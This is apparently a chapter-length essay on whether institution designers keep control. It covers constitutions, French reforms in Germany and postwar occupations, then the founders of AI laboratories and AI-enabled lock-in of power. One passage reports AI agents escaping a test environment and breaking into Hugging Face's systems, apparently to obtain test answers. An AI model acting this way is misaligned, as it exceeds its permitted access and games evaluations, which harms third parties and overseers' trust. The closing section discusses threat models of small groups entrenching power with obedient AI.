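Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted, among the features that drafters control. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was harder to amend by the same amount. If the risk were constant, about 0.7 per cent of the first kind and 4 per cent of the second would end each year. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention helped in democracies but not in dictatorships, where votes are poor evidence of public support.

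Constitutions that are easy to amend appear to last longer partly because researchers count an amended constitution as the same one. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, report that Norwegians have made 316 amendments to their 1814 constitution, in 67 different years. At first only property owners and officials could vote, and Jews could not enter the country. Norway is now a parliamentary democracy in which every adult citizen can vote. If Norwegians had made the same changes by writing four new constitutions, researchers would count five shorter-lived constitutions instead of one very long-lived one. Even so, a country that can change its rules by an agreed procedure avoids the risks of discarding all of them at once.

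Elkins and colleagues expected detailed constitutions to adapt badly and fail sooner, but found that longer ones lasted slightly better. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that parties who can agree on details already trust each other, that detail makes violations easier to recognise, and that it gives interest groups something to defend. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, so the same data can't confirm it.

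Only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted 100 years. The American constitution is the oldest still in force, but it is a poor guide for drafters. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that it is unusually hard to amend, short on detail and the product of a narrow group, all of which should have shortened its life. The chapter compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking.

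### Why designers lose control

Like Elster, the political scientist Paul Pierson distrusted attempts to explain institutions by their benefits. In *The Limits of Design* (2000), he argued that such explanations work only if the designers were far-sighted and well informed, or if learning or competition later corrected their mistakes. He thought that in politics, often neither condition holds.

Politicians have short time horizons. Suppose that under a new voting rule the governing party would win ten extra seats at the next election, then lose four seats at each of the five elections after that. The party would lose ten seats overall, but a leader who plans to retire after one more term would gain by adopting the rule.

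Designers also have mixed motives, and may accept a clause to close a deal without caring what it does. In *The Path to European Integration* (1994), Pierson argued that European governments lost some control over the institutions they set up, partly because they were preoccupied with short-term concerns. For example, the Treaty of Rome of 1957 promised men and women equal pay largely because France already had such a rule and feared cheaper competitors. Most governments did little about it. In 1976, the European Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian air stewardess's case that workers could enforce the promise in their national courts.

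Even careful designers can misjudge which parts of a plan will matter. Canada's founders wanted a strong central government in 1867, having just watched the United States fight a civil war. They left hospitals, schools and charities to the provinces because these seemed minor. A century later, health and education were among the largest government expenses, and Canada had become one of the less centralised federations.

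Finally, other people inherit what the designers built. The framers of the American constitution had state legislatures choose senators to give the states a voice in the federal government. But a legislature could not recall a senator during a six-year term, and senators came to ignore its instructions. In 1913 an amendment gave the choice to voters. The Bolsheviks created the post of general secretary in April 1922 to run the party's offices, and Stalin used it to fill those offices with his supporters.

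Badly designed institutions can last because people are slow to correct them. A firm that misjudges its customers loses sales within months, but a country that rewrites its constitution every 17 years gets only about six attempts in a century. So much else changes between attempts that nobody can be sure which rule caused which result. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Pierson argued that people adapt to the rules they have, which makes change harder the longer it is delayed, and that those who benefit from a rule can often block its repeal. Competition also does little to remove bad designs, because a country with a bad constitution rarely disappears.

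If competition rarely removes bad political rules, a rule's survival is weak evidence of its quality. This also weakens the argument that selection produces good institutions. Imitation may not help much either. Elkins and colleagues found that countries were more likely to replace their constitutions when their neighbours had just done so, too soon for anyone to know whether the neighbours' new rules worked.

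Pierson gives good reasons why designs go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do. To find out whether a design improved on what it replaced, we need to compare places that adopted it with similar places that didn't.

### French rules in German territories

Germany offered such a comparison after the French Revolution. From the 1790s, French armies occupied some of its many small states but not others. In the territories they controlled, the French abolished the guilds that restricted entry to trades, ended the remaining feudal dues and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law.

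Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, compared 19 German territories, eight of which the French had ruled for between three and 19 years. They had no good income figures for the period, so they used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants. Their main comparison covers the territories west of the river Elbe:

| Year | Urban share, occupied | Urban share, not occupied | Gap in points |
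|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

The gap had shrunk slightly by 1850 and then grew quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the reforms made it easier to start new businesses, but that this mattered little until industrial technology spread in the second half of the century. Their main estimate is that each year of French rule added 0.634 percentage points to a territory's urban share by 1900, or about 12 points for the territories that France held for 19 years.

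Some unoccupied states, such as Baden, also reformed, so Acemoglu and colleagues built an index of the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. In Brunswick by 1850, the civil code had applied for 6 years, the land reforms for 25, the end of serfdom for 26 and the abolition of guilds for 7, giving an index of 16. They used only the part of the index that French occupation could predict, because the French had chosen territories for defence and ideology, not for their economic prospects. Each extra year on the index was associated with an urbanisation rate about 0.29 percentage points higher. The Rhineland's index was 48 years higher than Saxony's in 1900, so on this estimate the reforms would have raised its urbanisation rate by about 14 percentage points relative to Saxony's.

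Hayek argued in 1960 that institutions have to evolve and that nobody can design them successfully. In the 2009 version of their article, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that the evidence did not support the view that evolved institutions are inherently superior to designed ones. In the published version, they were more cautious, writing that the reforms clearly did no harm but that the benefits were statistically significant only in some tests.

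Acemoglu and colleagues write that the French wanted to break the power of nobles, clergy and urban oligarchs and to surround France with friendly states. If the reforms did bring industrial growth, by their account it was a by-product. The friendly states collapsed with Napoleon's empire in 1813 and 1814.

The policy researcher David Manheim, arguing that reformers need a workable plan before they tear anything down, replied that France had tried its system at home for about a decade before exporting it. The German results are therefore weak evidence about systems that nobody has tried. His main point is right, although a decade overstates the trial period. France abolished its own guilds in 1791 and those of the Rhineland within a few years. Its civil code dates from 1804, and the new Kingdom of Westphalia had to adopt it less than four years later. Most of the reforms also removed something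 that already existed, which is easier than building a new organisation that works.

Other researchers doubt that the reforms had any effect. Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, went back to the histories of each territory and changed 31 of the 57 reform dates. They also dropped the abolition of serfdom, which had largely disappeared from western Germany before the French came. The averages for 1850 then look very different:

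| Territories | Reform index in 1850, Acemoglu and colleagues | Reform index in 1850, Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Not occupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Not occupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

On the new dates, the unoccupied territories reformed almost as early as the occupied ones, so French rule can have sped up reform only slightly. Kopsidis and Bromley add that only about 5 per cent of Germans lived under the French for more than six years, and that coal better explains industrial growth after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues had tested whether coal accounted for their result by leaving out the Ruhr, and got a similar estimate.

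Some of the new dates are debatable too. Kopsidis and Bromley treat Westphalia as having kept the substance of the civil code after Prussia took over in 1815. But according to *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards, 2021), landlords in most of Prussia outside the Rhineland again judged civil disputes among their former serfs for several decades.

Edwards's statistical objection is the most damaging. The 19 territories differ so much in size and in their time under French rule that, statistically, they amount to fewer than four independent cases. He recalculated the margin of error with a method suited to such small numbers and found that, by 1900, 19 years of French rule could have lowered urbanisation by as much as 33 points or raised it by as much as 41, so the data don't show whether French rule did great harm, great good or nothing.

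More detailed data on Prussian counties have not settled the matter. Lecce and Ogliari (2019) found that French reforms raised later incomes only in counties that were culturally close to France, which they measured mainly by the share of Protestants. Edwards reanalysed their data and found that they had not allowed for western Prussia's long-standing lead, although most of the occupied counties were there. After he adjusted for this and other regional differences, eight of his ten estimates of the reforms' effect were negative and none showed a clear benefit. However, Donges, Meier and Silva found in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (2023) that the counties occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. These counties were in and around the Rhineland, which was already Prussia's most advanced region in 1800, so part of that difference may predate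 the reforms.

The German evidence is therefore too weak to show that designed institutions work better than evolved ones. It doesn't support Hayek's side either, since nobody has shown that territories did worse because outsiders had designed their rules.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that imposed reforms succeed when they change many things at once and break the old elite's power, though they say they cannot prove this. They mention Germany and Japan after the Second World War as parallels.

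In February 1946 a group of American officials in Tokyo drafted a constitution for Japan in about a week. The Japanese parliament passed it with some changes, and it went unamended for its first 75 years. The occupiers also bought out landlords and sold the land to tenants, which cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. In West Germany the Allies set broad requirements for a constitution, and Germans wrote the Basic Law of 1949. Its drafters intended it to last only until the country reunited, but Germany kept it after reunification in 1990.

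Germany's postwar rule for removing a chancellor worked much as its drafters hoped. Under the Basic Law, parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. Under the Weimar Republic, parties that agreed on nothing else could combine to bring down a government, and Germany had about twenty cabinets in fourteen years. The Federal Republic had nine chancellors in its first 75 years, though prosperity and a small number of large parties also contributed to this stability.

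Japan's constitution has lasted without working as its drafters first intended. Article 9 bars Japan from ever maintaining armed forces. By 1950 the Americans were fighting in Korea and wanted Japanese help with defence, so the occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to create a police reserve with military equipment. The reserve became the Self-Defence Forces in 1954. Successive governments have interpreted Article 9 to permit these forces, which has allowed the text to survive.

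Germany and Japan are unusual among countries where outsiders have changed the government. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined seventy such cases from the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and building democratic institutions was not enough to produce democracy. Democracy tended to follow only where the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government. Germany and Japan met these conditions. Both had been industrial powers with elected parliaments, and Japan had given all adult men the vote in 1925.

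Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers about 120 leaders whom foreign powers removed over two centuries. Removing them made civil war more likely and did not improve relations between the intervening country and the target. Leaders installed by outsiders were also more likely than others to lose power violently. Downes argues that this is partly because such a leader risks a revolt if he does what his foreign backers want, and removal by those backers if he does what his people want. An invasion may also scatter the old army without disarming it, which leaves trained soldiers to start an insurgency.

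Outsiders tend to intervene in countries that already have serious problems, so their record would look bad whatever they did. Downes tried to correct for this by comparing similar countries, but no such comparison can be complete. Still, the correction would have to be very large to make Germany and Japan look typical. Elkins and colleagues counted 89 foreign occupations, 42 of which led to a new constitution. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution lasted 17 years, the average for all constitutions, until the Taliban returned in 2021.

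### Do a few great founders build the institutions that work?

Samo Burja, who runs the research firm Bismarck Analysis, offers a more optimistic view of design in his manuscript *Great Founder Theory* (2020). He argues that most institutions do not do what they are supposed to do, and that the few that work well were built by exceptional founders who designed them around an understanding of how to get people to cooperate. Other people then copy these organisations imperfectly. When a founder leaves, the institution decays unless the successor gets both the founder's power and skill, which seldom happens.

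The Rule of Saint Benedict fits the theory fairly well. Benedict of Nursia wrote it in Italy in about 530 to govern a monastery, with instructions on electing an abbot, dividing the day and correcting the monks. Monasteries still follow it almost 1,500 years later. But its spread depended on a later government as well as on good design. For centuries it was one rule among many, and it became standard in much of Western Europe after the emperor Louis the Pious and his adviser Benedict of Aniane imposed it on the monasteries of the Frankish empire in 816 and 817.

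Burja is more convincing about succession than about founders. Khomeini designed an office that depended on a cleric with great personal authority, and none of his successors has matched him. But the theory as a whole is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. If an institution declines after its founder dies, the explanation could be that the founder failed to pass on the skill. If it flourishes, the founder could have chosen a good successor, or a second founder could have renewed it. Incomplete records could also explain why nobody can name a founder.

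Looking only at successes makes the problem worse, as it does in studies of revolutionaries. Even if luck alone decided which institutions lasted, biographers would find vision and discipline in the founders who succeeded. They would probably not write about the many equally visionary and disciplined founders who failed.

A fair test of Burja's theory would take a list of new institutions and ask experts to grade the founders using only what was known at the time. If the grades did not predict which institutions were working well thirty years later, that would count against the theory. So would evidence that institutions often improved through many small changes with no outstanding person behind them. Norway is close to an example of this. A convention of 112 men, including 37 peasants, wrote its constitution, and parliaments rebuilt it a few clauses at a time over the next two centuries.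 Burja could reply that Norway borrowed most of its ideas from founders elsewhere, but then he should specify in advance how much borrowing the theory allows.

### Conditions that seem to help

The cases suggest several conditions under which a design is more likely to last and do roughly what its makers wanted. Only the first rests on a large number of them:

| Condition | Main support | Strength of the evidence |
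|---|---|---|
| People can amend the rules without discarding them | Hundreds of constitutions | Good, though the counting method exaggerates it |
| The aims are narrow | Gamson's 53 American protest groups | Moderate, and from one country |
| The design copies a model that already works | Czechoslovakia after 1989, Meiji Japan | A few cases, with many exceptions |
| The old elite can no longer block the reforms | West Germany, Japan | Two main cases, with a clear counterexample |
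| Somebody enforces the rules for a long time | West Germany, Japan | A few cases, and the German counties don't support it |

Copying a tested model has often failed. Many Latin American states copied the US presidency in the nineteenth century, in a region where constitutions have lasted 12.4 years on average. Argentina's constitution of 1853, which drew heavily on the US one, is among the few that have lasted. Czechoslovakia had help from its neighbours as well as their model to copy.

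Breaking the old elite can also backfire. In May 2003 the American authorities in Iraq dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. This left hundreds of thousands of armed or experienced people with no stake in the new order, and some joined the insurgency. Japan's army had dispersed just as suddenly in 1945, but the emperor had ordered it to surrender, and the occupiers kept both him and most of the civil service. Success seems to have depended on giving the defeated a tolerable place in the new system as well as leaving them no means of restoring the old one.

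Edwards compared 19 years of French rule with three or six and found no sign that longer enforcement had a different effect. Long enforcement can also keep a design in place without making people want it. The Soviet Union maintained communist governments in Eastern Europe for about forty years, and most of them fell within months once it became clear that Soviet troops would no longer defend them. By contrast, West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955 and Japan in 1952. American troops stayed in both countries, but by then their own voters and parties were keeping the new rules in place.

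## Have the founders of AI laboratories kept control of what they started?

Founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google early and never won back its independence. None of the three groups has kept commercial competition from setting the pace of their work, though the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried. The laboratories are a useful present-day test of whether planners can steer outcomes, because their founders wrote down their intentions and designed rules to hold their companies to them. The test is small and unfinished, since it covers only three laboratories and the oldest dates from 2010.

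### How soon founders usually lose the top job

Most founders of ordinary start-ups stop running them within a few years. Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half the founders were no longer chief executive when their company was three years old, and only 40 per cent still were by the fourth year. Fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering. In a talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman gave a slower rate of replacement, saying that almost half had been replaced after about four years and that three quarters of those had been fired.

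If half of the remaining founders leave every three years, 25 per cent would still be in charge after six years, which is roughly Anthropic's age, and 8 per cent after eleven, which is OpenAI's. If half leave every four years, the figures are 35 and 15 per cent. These estimates are rough, because founders who survive the early years may then be less likely to leave.

Founders lose control because they need other people's money and skills. Investors want board seats in return for capital, and the board chooses the chief executive. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied two levels of founder control, the chief executive's job and the board, using data on 6,130 American start-ups. Each level a founder kept was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0 per cent lower. At 20 per cent a level, a company worth $100 million without founder control would be worth $64 million with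 a founder who kept both. Low valuations could also be part of the reason founders keep control, since investors have little reason to take over a weak company.

AI laboratories need far more outside money than most start-ups, so Wasserman's argument suggests that their founders should lose control quickly, and some did. In March 2024 Emad Mostaque resigned as head of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, left his second company, Inflection AI, for Microsoft. Both companies were less than five years old. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic get more attention because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample.

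### OpenAI

In *Introducing OpenAI* (December 2015), the founders described a non-profit company that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, free of any need to make money. They would encourage their researchers to publish and share any patents. The announcement listed eleven founders, with Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs.

Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, and they fell out over who would control a company able to raise it. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a fellow founder, that the structure he wanted would give him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk left the board in February 2018.

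In a charter published that April, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, with Altman as chief executive. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept legal control of the company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the company.

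The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

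The directors had the legal right to remove their chief executive but no means of keeping the staff, and without the staff they would have controlled little. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. The outcome could have been very different. Sutskever testified in 2025 that during those days the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

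In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so this right gave outsiders little additional power over the company.

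Ten years after OpenAI was announced, Altman and Brockman held its top posts, and at least eight of the other nine founders had left. Two in eleven is 18 per cent, almost the same as the share of revolutionary planners in the four rosters who held high office after ten years, though one company is not enough to establish a rate.

Revolutionaries who lost power often went to prison or died, whereas people who left OpenAI have founded or joined rival laboratories. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. John Schulman, another of the eleven, is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI after its founding, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. People who lose an argument at an AI laboratory can start another, and investors readily fund them, so disputes over who should control AI have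 repeatedly added competitors.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. As conditions of the sale, they negotiated a ban on military use of their technology and the creation of an ethics board at Google. Google never announced who sat on that board.

The founders then spent years seeking a legal structure closer to a non-profit's, so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist. Its accounts for 2019 record a loss of about £477 million, and its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year.

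Hassabis lost the argument about independence but gained influence inside Google. After OpenAI's sudden success with ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April 2023 and put him in charge of the combined group. But he now led the company's response to a commercial rival. In February 2025 Google dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

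Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, becoming its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) links the change to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that an update to Google's main model, due in June, had not appeared. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. It is not publicly known whether Google pushed Hassabis to step down.

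Hassabis did very well by Wasserman's measure. If half of founders leave every three or four years, only about 2 to 6 per cent would last 16 years, as he did. But Google owned the company for the last twelve of those years and could overrule him, so holding the title of chief executive is a poor measure of control.

### Anthropic

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why he and his colleagues founded a company to build something they thought dangerous. He believed that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI. He thought a careful company could publish safety methods for others to use, and could attract staff and customers whom its rivals would want to win back. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic, and writes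 that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic was more cautious about this in March 2023, when it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had also trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

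Anthropic's founders tried to restrain both themselves and future shareholders with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Fortune's article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* describes the voting rules in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company of seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share. This control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would not reduce the holding company's vote.

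The arrangement avoids the trade-off Wasserman found between keeping control and raising money. Investors accepted it because they wanted a stake in a leading AI company and had few other options. The trust should be able to stop the founders, since it chooses most of the directors who could dismiss them, but nobody knows what would happen if it tried. OpenAI's board had the same power in 2023 and dismissed Sam Altman, but pressure from the staff led to his reinstatement.

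### Did they get what they wanted?

The founders have done better at keeping their positions than at meeting their aims:

| Laboratory | Stated aim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research free of the need to make money (2015) | Abandoned |
| OpenAI | Help a safety-conscious rival rather than race it (2018) | Not applied |
| DeepMind | Use AI to advance science | Largely met |
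| DeepMind | Independent control of very powerful AI | Failed |
| Anthropic | Succeed commercially while building carefully | Commercial success; the care is in dispute |
| Anthropic | Avoid speeding up AI progress (2023) | Abandoned |

OpenAI's promise to help a rival is the clearest test, because it described a situation that may now have arrived. Anthropic calls itself a safety-conscious company, and Karpf (2026) judges in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is winning the race. OpenAI has kept competing. It could reply that it is just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic does not share its values. Because the charter left OpenAI to judge both points itself, the promise was never likely to bind it.

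DeepMind's scientific record is the best result in the table. Its program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google supplied the money and computers for that work, so the sale probably helped the founders reach this aim, even though it ended their independence. Engadget reports that the company has since disbanded the AlphaFold team as it tries to catch up with its rivals.

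### Can the leaders slow the field down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many of them had influence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories also had different aims. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

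A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. In September, Amodei cited this incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors as reasons to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with China. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators.

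When Anthropic's CEO called for the AI industry to slow down, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed him within days. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk doubted that research itself would slow. If these four men together could set the field's pace, the field should have slowed that autumn.

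The founders needed governments to help slow AI development, but governments mostly refused. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America could not pause because China would not. In China, the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) give advice on avoiding this in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

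On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei and Brockman, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a committee of independent directors. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI.

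The laboratories also slowed down slightly on their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders write that in September they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models to do safety work, and that this put them at a real competitive disadvantage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays, and a delay at one company does not hold back the others.

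Both companies made new proposals on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They would measure this mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game this measure. The two leading companies therefore agree that limits are needed, but they have not yet agreed on what should be limited.

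Some critics think the leaders could do more but do not want to. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that strict rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply. Bullock suggests a good test of Anthropic's willingness, which is to write the bill that the essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

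Even sincere support might not be enough to pass such a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Trump to be the main obstacle, because Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. After the November elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted for a bill, an override would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

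### Did the people who warned about AI speed it up?

Some of the first people to worry about advanced AI also helped create the companies now racing to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. At first he wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. By about 2003 he had given up that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

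Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was describing one of his harshest critics, but his own letters support part of the claim. In May 2015 he had written to Musk that since nobody could stop AI, it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. Fear of what one laboratory might do with AI thus helped to start the next, and did so again when Amodei's group left OpenAI.

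Safety research also made AI easier to sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped it would help align more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continued text into one that followed instructions, and it became an essential part of ChatGPT. Christiano argued in 2023 that this work had sped up AI only modestly and had been worth doing.

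Defenders of the early advocates argue that Yudkowsky's institute probably had little effect on the race by trying to build a safe AI itself, because DeepMind took a different technical approach and had no reason to fear being beaten. They say his talk about how powerful AI could become had more influence, but that it also created the field of alignment research. The main technical advances did not depend on the movement either. A University of Toronto team set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 with a program that recognised images, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

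How much the advocates mattered depends on how many other people would have started the race without them. Suppose each laboratory has a 30 per cent chance each year of making the breakthrough that sets off a race. With three laboratories, the average wait is about 1.5 years. With two, it is about two years, so the founders of the third laboratory brought the race forward by about five months. If there were only two laboratories, removing one would lengthen the wait from about two years to 3.3, a difference of about 16 months.

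Few groups were trying to build AGI in 2010, so the people who helped start DeepMind may have changed the timing more than anyone could by founding another laboratory today. They probably made the race to build AGI start earlier, but it would probably have begun without them. Large companies were already investing in AI by 2014 and had commercial reasons to continue.

### Competition or particular people?

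The strongest evidence that competition decides what AI laboratories do is how similar they have become. OpenAI began as a charity, DeepMind became part of a large company, and Anthropic gave a trust power over its board. All three now sell access to their models, keep the details of the best ones secret and depend on very large investments. Google has announced plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this convergence, since a laboratory that refused to raise money or release products would have fallen behind. The three also share investors and former colleagues, so some of the similarity may come from copying one another.

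Particular people affected which companies were competing and when, so competition does not explain everything. If Altman's staff had not followed him in November 2023, Anthropic's leaders might have ended up running both companies, leaving one fewer leading competitor. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, one of the two leading laboratories would not exist. It is much harder to say whether the race would have been slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example has encouraged other companies to race as well as to adopt its safety practices.

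Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators is the best recent example of one leader changing what rivals do. Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for other companies, Altman promised the same within days, and the White House accord included outside evaluation by the end of the month. Amodei was not the only cause, since the Hugging Face break-in had already given every company a reason to accept more scrutiny. The promise was also easier to match than a slowdown, because a company can admit evaluators without delaying its next model.

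## Would advanced AI make it easier for a small group to hold power and fix its aims?

Advanced AI would probably make it easier for a small group to hold power if AI systems could replace most soldiers and officials and would reliably obey the group. It is much less certain that the group could also fix its aims permanently. The founders of AI laboratories have struggled to steer their own industry, but other people could use AI to hold power, and heads of state are better placed to do so than the founders are.

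In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume AI systems, which do not exist yet, that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that such systems would make lock-in feasible, where a set of rulers, values or rules becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They say much less about how likely lock-in is.

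AI would not affect all the historical causes of lost power and drifting aims equally:

| Why planners lost power or saw their aims drift | What advanced AI might change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| They depended on soldiers and officials | Machines could do the work without refusing orders | The need for machines that really are obedient |
| Rivals in the ruling group removed them | A ruler could dismiss allies without losing their labour | The struggle over whom the machines obey |
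| They had poor information | Fewer false reports and better forecasts | Uncertainty about untried policies |
| Other states attacked or outcompeted them | A large lead in AI could make one state dominant | Competition between states that are evenly matched |
| They died, and successors changed course | AI could go on enforcing a founder's instructions | Mistakes in the instructions, and founders who change their minds |

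### Ruling without soldiers

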